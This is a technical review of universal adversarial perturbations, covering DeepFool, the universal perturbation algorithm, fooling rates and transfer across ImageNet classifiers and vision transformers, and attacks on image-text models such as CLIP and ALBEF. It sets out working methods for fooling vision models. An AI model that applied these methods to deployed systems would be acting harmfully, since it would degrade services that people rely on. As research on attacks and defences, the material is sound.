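# Universal adversarial perturbations: from image classifiers to models that match images and text

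## Background: image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and image-text models

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern that changes a neural network's output on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for networks that sort photographs into categories. Other researchers then looked for them in models that relate images to text, for instance by finding the caption that belongs to a photograph. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, reported that methods carried over from classifiers worked poorly on these models, and attributed this to the methods using only the image. Evaluating that explanation requires some vocabulary from both fields, partly because they measure success differently.

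### Classifiers and per-image perturbations

An image classifier maps pixel values to one label from a fixed set. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the classifier experiments, has 1,000 labels. The network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

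Each image is then a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the border between regions, where the two highest scores tie. An adversarial perturbation is a change that moves an image across a boundary and that a person barely notices, if at all.

An attacker computes a per-image perturbation separately for each image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it as the smallest change r for which k(x + r) ≠ k(x), where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x. In the paper's opening example, the perturbation changes the label from "whale" to "turtle". The definition requires only that the label change, so it also covers images that the classifier had already mislabelled.

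### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of a vector, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel value, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a perturbation shifts all 150,528 values by 10 out of 255. Its l-infinity norm is 10, and its l2 norm is 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880. If it shifts only one value by 10, both norms are 10. An l-infinity limit therefore restricts how far each value can move, but not how many values move. An l2 limit restricts the two together, so an attacker can shift some values further by shifting fewer of them. With an l2 limit of 2,000, an attacker could shift every value by about 5, or shift 400 values by 100 each, and the larger shifts would probably show up as specks.

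The perturbation budget is the largest norm that the experimenters allow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set it at 2,000 in l2 or 10 in l-infinity for their universal perturbations. Images in their validation set had average norms of about 50,000 in l2 and 250 in l-infinity, so each budget is 4% of the corresponding average. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because a 224-by-224-pixel perturbation that changes every pixel value by 10 has an l2 norm nearly twice the l2 budget.

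Researchers on image-text models write budgets as fractions because they rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. A budget of 2/255 allows a shift of up to 2 on the original scale. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) and *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 2/255 for per-image perturbations. Fang and colleagues used 12/255 for universal perturbations, which is six times as large and slightly above the classifier budget of 10. All three groups also let the attacker replace one word of the caption, so many of their success rates measure the combined effect of changing the image and the text.

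### DeepFool

The smallest step that changes an image's label is hard to find exactly because real decision boundaries curve. DeepFool approximates them as flat. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and its length is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the rate at which that gap closes along the path. For example, a photograph might score 5 for dog, 4 for fox and 3 for cat. If moving one unit in the best direction for each class closes the gap between dog and fox by 1 and the gap between dog and cat by 4, the fox boundary is one unit away and the cat boundary is half a unit away. DeepFool therefore steps towards cat, even though fox has the second-highest score. Because the real boundary curves, the step may fall short, so DeepFool repeats the approximation and step from each new point until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation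 by 2% to move the image clear of the boundary.

DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the true minimum. It still found much smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step using only the signs of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average DeepFool perturbation had an l2 norm 0.19% of the image's, against 4.7% for the single-step method at a size that fooled the network on 90% of images. The universal algorithm uses DeepFool as its inner step, but its 4% budget for a single perturbation across all images is about twenty times what DeepFool needed on average per image on the same network, assuming the two papers measured image norms the same way.

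Much of the later work fixes a limit on the perturbation's size, then searches within that limit for the most damaging pattern. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and brings the pattern back within the limit if it exceeds it. Zhang's group and Lu's group both ran ten such steps per image.

### Models that relate images to text

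*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector of fixed length. A second network, the text encoder, turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. The two embeddings are compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

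Before training, those angles mean nothing. Contrastive training gives them meaning by taking a batch of N matching pairs, forming all N × N pairings, and adjusting both encoders so that similarity rises for the N real pairs and falls for the rest. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the highest similarities dominate the sum. CLIP averages this with the mirror-image loss for each caption. Formally it is a classifier's loss in which the other captions in the batch play the part of the wrong labels, and with CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs each image has 32,767 of them. The loss rewards a caption for sitting nearer to its image than other captions do, which leaves room for image embeddings and text embeddings to occupy separate regions, a separation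 known as the modality gap.

CLIP can also classify images. The user embeds the names or descriptions of the labels, and CLIP picks the label whose embedding is nearest to the image's. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Because the labels can be any text the user supplies, an attacker who computes a perturbation against one list of captions cannot assume that the model will later be used with the same list.

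ALBEF and TCL add fusion layers that combine image and text features. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, built ALBEF from a 12-layer image encoder, a 6-layer text encoder and 6 fusion layers. They trained the separate encoders contrastively, and the fusion layers to judge whether an image and a caption belong together and to fill in missing words. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, kept this three-part design for TCL and added contrastive terms within each kind of data, so that two altered copies of one photograph also get similar features. CLIP has no fusion layers and combines image and text only when it computes their similarity score. Zhang and colleagues therefore call ALBEF and TCL "fused" models and CLIP an "aligned" one.

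### The cross-modal tasks

A cross-modal task is one whose answer depends on the relation between an image and a text. Four of them recur in the experiments:

- Image-text retrieval: find the matching captions for an image, or the matching image for a caption. Recall at 1, 5 or 10 (R@1, R@5, R@10) is the share of queries with a correct match among the top 1, 5 or 10 results.
- Image captioning: write a sentence that describes an image. Automatic metrics compare it with captions that people wrote. BLIP, another image-text model, is the usual target here.
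- Visual grounding: locate the part of an image that a phrase describes.
- Visual entailment: decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open.

Li and colleagues treat entailment as a classification task with three labels, and ALBEF chooses among them using the output of its fusion layers. They also warn that the test data are reportedly noisy.

Most attacks on image-text models target retrieval on two collections, Flickr30K (31,783 images) and MSCOCO (123,287 images). Each image has about five captions, so an image query has several right answers and a caption query has one. Clean performance is therefore higher from image to caption. The larger version of ALBEF, trained on 14 million images, reached an R@1 of 95.9% from image to caption and 85.6% from caption to image on Flickr30K, and 77.6% and 60.7% on MSCOCO.

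CLIP ranks candidates by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF and TCL use similarity to draw up a shortlist, then rank it by a matching score from the fusion layers. A perturbation can therefore make retrieval fail in ALBEF either by pushing the true caption off the shortlist or by lowering its matching score.

### Fooling rate and attack success rate

Classifier papers usually report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Retrieval papers report an attack success rate, which Fang and colleagues define as the share of originally correct matches that become wrong.

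The fooling rate and the success rate used in retrieval can differ widely. Suppose a classifier labels six of ten images correctly, and a perturbation changes three of the correct labels and all four incorrect ones. The fooling rate counts every changed label, so it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The success rate counts only changes to labels that were correct, so it is 3 out of 6, or 50%. A second perturbation that changes only the six correct labels has a lower fooling rate, 60%, but a success rate of 100%. Neither rate can be calculated from the other, because the fooling rate doesn't depend on which labels were originally correct.

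An attack on retrieval can change the top result and still fail. With five correct captions per image, the perturbation may replace one correct caption with another.

Even the phrase "attack success rate" covers several counts. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2023) subtracts the result on perturbed inputs from the result on clean ones. *VEAttack* (2025) uses the share of perturbed queries whose true match is missing from the top results, with no allowance for queries that failed before the attack. On the ten images and the first perturbation, the four counts give four answers:

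| Count | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 7 of 10 labels changed | 70% |
| Originally correct answers that became wrong | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Clean result minus perturbed result | 6 correct before, 4 after | 20 points |
| Wrong answers after the attack | 6 of 10 | 60% |

With no perturbation at all, the last count would already stand at 40%.

The published figures differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues reported a success rate of 73.8% for their own method, Co-Attack, against the vision-transformer version of CLIP (image to caption, R@1, Flickr30K). Lu and colleagues reported 93.25% for the same attack on the same model and data with the same budgets. Zhang's group never defined the measure, and later papers disagree about what they meant. *Exploring Transferability* says they subtracted recall under attack from clean recall, while Fang's group says they used the share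 of originally correct pairs that the attack broke. The numbers from Zhang's group look more like subtraction. On MSCOCO, from caption to image, Co-Attack's rate against CLIP rises from 32% at R@1 to 65% at R@10. One would expect this rise if the rate cannot exceed clean recall, which is much lower at R@1. Zhang's and Lu's experiments also used different step sizes, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

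For retrieval, the best of these measures is the share of originally correct matches that become wrong, because it is zero for a perturbation that has no effect and 100% for one that makes every correct match wrong, regardless of the model's original accuracy.

### White-box tests and black-box transfer

In a white-box test, experimenters try the perturbation on the same model they used to compute it. In a black-box transfer test, they compute it on a model they can access, the surrogate, and try it on a different model, the target. Transfer is much harder to achieve, but it more closely matches the situation of an attacker who cannot inspect the target's weights.

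Lu's group measured how well perturbations transfer between models, using their own per-image method, which changes both image and caption. Perturbations computed on ALBEF succeeded in 97.24% of cases on ALBEF itself, 45.42% on TCL and 33.38% on the vision-transformer CLIP (image-to-caption retrieval, R@1, Flickr30K). ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture but different training objectives, so sharing an architecture was not enough to preserve the effect. For CLIP, the group also had to shrink the images to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have weakened the perturbations.

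Most of the apparent transfer to CLIP may come from replacing one word of the caption. That change alone succeeded in 29.33% of cases, while an attack on the image alone succeeded in 8.96%.

A universal perturbation can be tested on new images as well as on new models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their patterns on 10,000 training images and measured the fooling rate on 50,000 others, and Fang's group also kept their test images separate from the training data. A white-box result for a universal perturbation is therefore already a test on unseen images, whereas a per-image perturbation is tested on the same image it was computed for.

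## The founding experiment: one perturbation against six image classifiers

DeepFool runs a new search for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether an attacker could search once and add the resulting pattern, unchanged, to photographs not used in the search. They defined what such a pattern has to achieve, then wrote an algorithm to look for one.

### The two conditions

Let μ be the distribution of natural images and v a candidate pattern, with k(x) again standing for the label of image x. The pattern is universal if

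1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ for an image x drawn from μ.

Here ξ is the maximum size of the perturbation, measured in the chosen norm p, and δ is the share of images that may keep their label. With ξ = 10 in l-infinity and δ = 0.2, a pattern qualifies if it shifts no pixel value by more than 10 and changes the label of at least 80% of images. The experimenter chooses both numbers, so universality is a matter of degree. A pattern that changes 78% of labels qualifies at δ = 0.25 but not at δ = 0.2.

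The probability in the second condition is over randomly drawn images. For any one photograph, whether v changes the label is fixed. Nobody can check the condition on all natural images, so the experimenters estimate the probability by measuring the fooling rate on a sample that the algorithm never used.

### Algorithm 1

The algorithm takes a set X of images and starts from v = 0, a pattern that changes nothing. It then works through X one image at a time:

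1. Check whether the current v already changes the label of image x. If it does, skip the image.
2. Otherwise run DeepFool from x + v, which gives (approximately) the smallest extra push that changes the label.
3. Add that push to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector inside the budget. For an l2 budget this shrinks the whole vector. For an l-infinity budget it cuts back only the values that exceed ξ.
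5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on X. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ, and make another pass if not.

An example with only two pixel values shows what these steps do. Let v = (v1, v2), and consider three images. The first changes label once v1 reaches 1, the second once v2 reaches 1, and the third once v1 + v2 reaches 2.5.

From (0, 0), the shortest push for the first image is one unit along v1, which gives (1, 0). Since v2 is still zero, the second image needs a push of one unit along v2, which gives (1, 1). The third image needs v1 + v2 to reach 2.5, and the sum is now 2. The shortest push is perpendicular to the line v1 + v2 = 2.5, so it adds 0.25 to each value. This gives (1.25, 1.25), which changes all three labels.

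With an l2 budget of 1.5, the first two vectors still fit, since their lengths are 1 and 1.41. The last has length 1.77, so step 4 shrinks it to about (1.06, 1.06). The sum of its two values falls to 2.12, and the third image goes back to its original label. Further passes can't change that label again, because no vector of length 1.5 has two values that add up to more than about 2.12. If the target is 60%, the algorithm stops here with two of the three labels changed. The steps as written would never end with a target of 90%, so an implementation needs a cap on the number of passes.

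The order of the images matters too. If the algorithm visits the first image, then the third, then the second, under the same budget, the first pass ends near (1.21, 0.88), where only the first image has changed label. The second image doesn't change label until the fourth pass.

This example is easier than it could be because all three images respond to pushes in roughly the same direction. Suppose a fourth image changed label only when v1 fell to −1. Its push would undo the first image's, the next pass would undo that, and no single v could change both labels. The algorithm doesn't prevent such conflicts, so it can succeed on thousands of images only if their decision boundaries lie in compatible directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for such shared directions by analyzing singular values.

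"Universal adversarial perturbations" claims only that the algorithm finds a universal perturbation that fits the budget, not the smallest one. DeepFool minimises the l2 length of each push even when the budget is in l-infinity, so some pushes may use more of that budget than necessary. A pass over m images takes at most m runs of DeepFool. Once the search is over, attacking a new photograph only requires adding the perturbation to it.

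### Fooling rates on six networks

The experiment used six convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. For each network, the group computed one perturbation for the l-infinity budget of 10 and another for the l2 budget of 2,000. The set X contained 10,000 training images, an average of ten per label. The group tested the perturbations on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

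| Network | l-infinity, images in X | l-infinity, validation | l2, images in X | l2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The rates on new images are almost the same as on the images the algorithm used. The largest drop is 2.4 points, for VGG-19 under the l2 budget. This consistency is the strongest part of the result, because an algorithm that adds up perturbations made for individual images could easily have produced a pattern that worked only on those images.

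Which network looks most vulnerable depends on the perturbation budget. VGG-16 has the second-lowest fooling rate on the validation set under the l-infinity budget but the highest under the l2 budget, so a robustness ranking based on only one half of the table would be unreliable.

Any change of this size will flip some labels, so the experiment needs a control. On CaffeNet, random vectors with an l2 norm of 2,000 changed the label of 10% of validation images, while the universal perturbation changed 85% at the same norm. This control covers only the l2 budget. A random pattern that uses the full l-infinity budget can have nearly twice that l2 norm and would presumably flip more than 10% of labels, but hardly enough to explain rates of 78% and above.

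The claim that people barely notice the perturbation has weaker support. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues base it on the ratio of norms and twelve example pictures, eight from the validation set and four taken with a mobile phone. They report no test with human viewers.

With 50,000 validation images, sampling error on each rate is about 0.2 points. Differences between implementations look much larger. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the original method as a baseline in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, with 10,000 images and a budget of 10/255. They got 75.4% on VGG-16 and 74.8% on VGG-19, close to the first results, but only 55.0% on GoogLeNet and 57.4% on ResNet-152, which is 24 and 27 points lower. They report the original figures in one comparison and the lower ones in another, without explaining the difference. Different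 network weights or fewer passes over the data could explain it, and researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline they hope to beat. The original rates for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are probably best read as what the method can reach when its inventors run it.

### How many images the algorithm needs

The group then shrank X and repeated the computation for GoogLeNet. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed the label of more than 30% of the validation set, even though those images could cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The perturbation must therefore exploit something that images of different classes have in common, at least in how the network processes them.

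The rerun by Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave weaker results here as well. With 500 images, they obtained 15.9% on GoogLeNet and 18.0% on ResNet-152, but 48.7% on AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is based. Whether a few hundred images are enough seems to depend heavily on the network, and perhaps on the implementation.

The result also depends on the order of the images in X. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X five times and computed a perturbation for GoogLeNet from each ordering. The five patterns look alike, but no pair had a normalised inner product above 0.1, so their directions are at least 84 degrees apart. A network can therefore have several quite different universal perturbations, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

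### Transfer between the six networks

To test black-box transfer, the group applied the l-infinity perturbation computed on each network to the other five. In the table below, each row is a surrogate, each column is a target, and the diagonal shows the white-box rates.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
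| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

The thirty off-diagonal entries average 52%. The highest are between networks of similar design. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and VGG-F and CaffeNet are both shallow networks with about the same layout. Perturbations also transfer between unlike designs, and no entry is below 39%.

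A perturbation's success on the network it was computed on is a poor guide to how well it transfers. The perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the two lowest success rates on their own networks, yet they transfer best, changing an average of 62% and 61% of the other networks' labels. Transfer is also asymmetric. A perturbation from VGG-16 changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, while one from GoogLeNet changed 39.2% of VGG-16's.

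Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations doubly universal, across images and across networks, and conclude that a pattern computed on VGG-19 is likely to change the label of a new image on an unknown network. This holds for the five other networks in the table, where the VGG-19 perturbation changed at least 53.6% of labels on each. In the rerun by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the VGG-19 perturbation changed 64.6% of labels on VGG-16 but only 36.6% on GoogLeNet and 30.5% on ResNet-152. All six networks in the original table are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet with the same 1,000 labels, so "unknown network" overstates what was tested.

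### Where the changed labels go

Algorithm 1 does not target a particular wrong label. DeepFool pushes each image across the boundary it estimates to be nearest, so one might expect the new labels to vary widely. To see which labels the images received, the group drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per label and an arrow from label i to label j wherever most images of class i received label j under the perturbation.

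The graph split into separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows within each cluster led to a single label, which the group called a dominant label. They hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so pushing an image in almost any suitable direction would move it into one of those regions.

The clustering was observed on one network with one perturbation. The graph also leaves out classes whose images scattered over many labels, because it draws an arrow only when most of a class's images receive the same label. The experiment didn't test the guess that large regions explain the clustering. Another explanation fits the graph equally well, which is that the network may classify the perturbation itself as the dominant class, and that this signal outweighs whatever the photograph shows.

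### Training the network on its own perturbations

The group tried to defend against the attack by training VGG-F, which had the highest l-infinity rate of the six, on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes over the training data, adding a randomly chosen one of the ten to each image with probability one half. For each image, they scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that changed the network's label, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting.

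They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. This is the right test, because a real attacker would adapt to the defence. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, while the network's error on clean images rose slightly. After a second round, with ten new perturbations and five more passes, the fooling rate was 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

This fine-tuning reduced the fooling rate by less than a fifth, and then the improvement stopped. Ten perturbations may cover only a few of the directions in which the network is vulnerable, so that a new run of the algorithm finds others. The five near-perpendicular patterns for GoogLeNet suggest this explanation, but nobody checked it on VGG-F. The experiment covered only one network, a small pool of perturbations and a short training run, so it doesn't rule out training as a defence, and later defences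 go further.

### What a fooling rate leaves open

The perturbations changed the classifiers' labels for most images, but summaries of the experiment sometimes omit "most". In an early survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) write in the introduction that universal perturbations can fool a classifier on "any" image, although their glossary adds "with high probability". The l-infinity perturbations left the labels of about 10,500 validation photographs (21.1%) unchanged on GoogLeNet and about 11,100 on VGG-19.

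A fooling rate of 79% is useful to an attacker who wants to degrade a service that handles thousands of pictures, but an attacker who needs one specific picture to get a wrong label can't tell from the rate whether that picture is among the 21% that resist. They could try several universal perturbations, or use DeepFool on that picture instead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't analyse which images resist, or whether the same ones resist every perturbation.

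The rates also count changed labels rather than errors, and the difference depends on how often the network was already wrong. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) gives GoogLeNet an accuracy of 69.8% on clean ImageNet images. If the GoogLeNet in the founding experiment was about as accurate, 30.2% of its labels were wrong before the perturbation was added. Even if the perturbation changed all of those, the remaining 48.7 points of the 78.9% would have to come from correct labels, which is 70% of all correct labels. The share of correct labels that became wrong would therefore be between 70% and 100%. The attack is powerful anywhere in that range, but the range is too wide for a reliable comparison with success rates in retrieval.

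The published rates also count trivial label changes. ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds, and a switch between two similar breeds counts as much as a switch from dog to bus. The dominant labels suggest that many of the changes were larger than a switch between similar breeds, but the rates don't separate small changes from large ones.

### Newer classifiers

The six networks date from 2012 to 2015, and researchers still test on them. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet as its main test models, and so do Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Many current image models, including one version of CLIP's image encoder, are instead vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combines information from all patches at once through a mechanism called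 attention.

Vision transformers have universal perturbations too. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, computed them with a newer algorithm because they considered the original slow and less effective. They kept the l-infinity budget of 10/255. In white-box tests, ViT-B/16 mislabeled 93.9% of the perturbed images and the larger ViT-L/16 mislabeled 84.8%, compared with 93.7% and 91.9% for two standard ResNets. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set of 92.5%, 83.5% and 85.6% for three sizes of DeiT, another vision transformer, and 96.4% for ResNet-50.

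A lower rate on a transformer can mean that the search was weaker. On the largest DeiT, an earlier method that *FG-UAP* uses for comparison reached only 69.3%, 16 points below FG-UAP's own result, while on ResNet-50 the two methods were within a point of each other. The same caution applies to the most recent measurement, by Wang and colleagues. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate patterns and needs no gradients. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16. The transformer lost least, but the group stopped the search after 64 generations and penalised large norms instead of setting a fixed limit on each pixel, so these figures can't be compared with those for ξ = 10.

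Transformers also differ widely among themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) covers networks that learned their image features without labels. Under one universal attack that needs no training images, ImageNet accuracy was 53.1%, 43.5%, 7.3% and 1.2% on four transformers, and 43.7% and 26.6% on two ResNets. The details of a transformer's design and training therefore seem to matter more than the fact that it is a transformer. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) adds that early claims of transformer robustness often rested on unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. Benz and colleagues' comparison is open to the same objection, because ViT-B/16 has about 87 million parameters to ResNet-50's 26 million and was first trained on a larger image collection. They acknowledge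 that they could hardly rule out such factors with publicly available models.

The two designs differ most clearly in transfer. Benz and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including labels that were already wrong before the perturbation, so the first row of this table gives the error rate without one.

| Computed on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
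| No perturbation | 9.3% | 10.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 32.7% | 46.4% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 42.1% | 84.8% | 41.6% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5% | 11.6% | 93.7% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 12.0% | 63.4% | 91.9% |

Perturbations from the two ResNets barely affected the transformers, raising their error by one to four points, while perturbations from the transformers raised the ResNets' error by 25 to 30 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. Perturbations computed on ViT-B changed an average of 40.5% of labels across five convolutional networks with a standard gradient method, and 54.6% with their own method. The founding experiment's double universality therefore doesn't extend to vision transformers, at least when the surrogate is a ResNet. An attacker targeting a vision transformer would do better to compute the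 perturbation on another transformer, though the rates between the two transformers in the table are only 33% and 42%.

MLP-Mixer, a network that also works on patches but uses neither convolution nor attention, was an exception in the tests by Benz and colleagues. It mislabelled more than 95% of images under every universal perturbation they tried, whichever network the perturbation came from. Per-image perturbations from the same ResNets caused errors on only 24% to 36% of images, despite a larger budget of 16/255. It is odd that a perturbation made for no particular image transfers so much better than one made for the image being tested, and the group says it has no clear explanation. Testing random patterns of the same size would show whether Mixer fails specifically under universal perturbations or under almost any strong fixed pattern.

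## Theory and measurement: why one perturbation works on many images

At an l2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation for CaffeNet changed 85% of labels, while a random vector changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried other vectors at similar norms, including a perturbation made for one random image and added to all the others, the sum of the per-image perturbations for the whole set X, and the average ImageNet image. All of them changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation. Some directions in pixel space must therefore be unusually effective on many images at once, since neither size alone nor adding up attacks on single images explains the result.

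There are two main kinds of explanation. Geometric explanations are based on the shape of the decision boundary around different images. In the feature explanation, the network detects features in the perturbation itself.

### How far a random vector gets

In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random vector's length points in any direction picked in advance. If an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary, a random vector therefore has to be about √d × r long to reach it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the limit for the universal perturbation.

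Dividing by √d gives the distance to the boundary. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the distance is about 52. The group doesn't state CaffeNet's input size, but the closely related AlexNet took images of 227 by 227 pixels in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018), and that size gives 51. As a rough check, the average DeepFool perturbation for AlexNet in the same experiments had a norm of 64 over 2,000 test images.

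A random vector of length 2,000 moves an image only about 5 units towards or away from a boundary 51 units away. The 10% of images that changed label presumably started much closer to a boundary than most. To cross a flat boundary at distance 51, a vector of that length needs a cosine of only 0.026 with the shortest path to the boundary, which is an angle of 88.5 degrees. A universal perturbation can therefore work even if it is nearly perpendicular to every image's shortest path. But its cosine with that path must be about ten times that of a random vector, and the same perturbation must achieve this for most images.

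### The matrix of boundary normals

One perturbation can change the classifier's output on many images if the shortest paths from those images to the decision boundary have directions in common. The smallest perturbation r(x) that takes image x to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so r(x) points along the boundary's normal near x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for n validation images, scaled each vector to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix N.

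They then computed the singular values of N. The first singular vector is the direction in pixel space along which the normals have the largest total squared component. Each later vector is the direction with the largest total among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and each singular value is the square root of the corresponding total. If all n normals were identical, the first singular value would be √n and the rest zero, while if they were all perpendicular to each other, every singular value would be 1. Singular values that fall quickly show that a few directions account for most of the normals.

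The singular values of N for CaffeNet decayed quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors decayed slowly. To test whether this mattered for attacks, the researchers drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they hadn't used to compute N. The vector changed CaffeNet's predicted label for nearly 38% of these images.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. If the normals lay entirely within the 100 dimensions and pointed in all directions equally often, a random vector from that subspace would move a typical image by 2,000/√100 = 200 units along its normal. Half the images would move away from their boundary, and about 40% would move at least 51 units towards it. The match with 38% is partly luck, because some of each normal lies outside the subspace, distances vary between images, and a classifier with 1,000 labels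 has other boundaries on the far side.

The group attributes the remaining gap between 38% and 85% to Algorithm 1, which searches for a good direction, whereas the test vector was random. That is plausible, but the experiment covers only one network and doesn't show that the algorithm's perturbation lies in this subspace.

### Flat boundaries and curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues turned the argument into two theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), later published as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations: a geometric perspective*. In both theorems, the unit of length is the distance from an image to the boundary, which is set to 1 for every image.

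The flat-boundary theorem makes two assumptions:

- Near each image, a vector that reaches the flat approximation of the boundary, in one direction or the other, changes the label.
- There is a subspace of m dimensions that contains at least a fraction c of the length of nearly every normal.

Then there is a vector v, no longer than √(em) / (δc), such that x + v or x − v gets a new label for at least a share 1 − δ of images x. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The proof uses a random v of this length from the subspace. For any one image, the chance that v or −v crosses the boundary is at least 1 − δ. The fooling rate averaged over all draws is therefore also at least 1 − δ, so at least one v must have a fooling rate that high.

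The theorem guarantees a direction whose sign the attacker may choose for each image, which is weaker than guaranteeing one fixed pattern that works across images. With two labels and a single flat boundary, for example, pushing every image in the same direction moves one class across the boundary and the other class further from it.

The bound is also too loose to explain what happened on CaffeNet. The group notes that m is typically larger than the number of labels for deep networks. With m = 1,000, c = 1 and δ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is 260 times the distance to the boundary, or about 13,000 in CaffeNet's pixel units, while the actual perturbation had a norm of 2,000.

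Curvature can account for shorter perturbations. Suppose an image lies 1 unit inside the edge of a disc of radius R. If it moves sideways, perpendicular to the shortest path out, it leaves the disc after √(2R − 1) units, which is about 10 if R is 50 and 3 if R is 5. If the edge were flat, the image would never cross it by moving sideways. Sideways movement matters because most vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given normal. Curvature also removes the problem with signs, since moving sideways in either direction leaves the disc.

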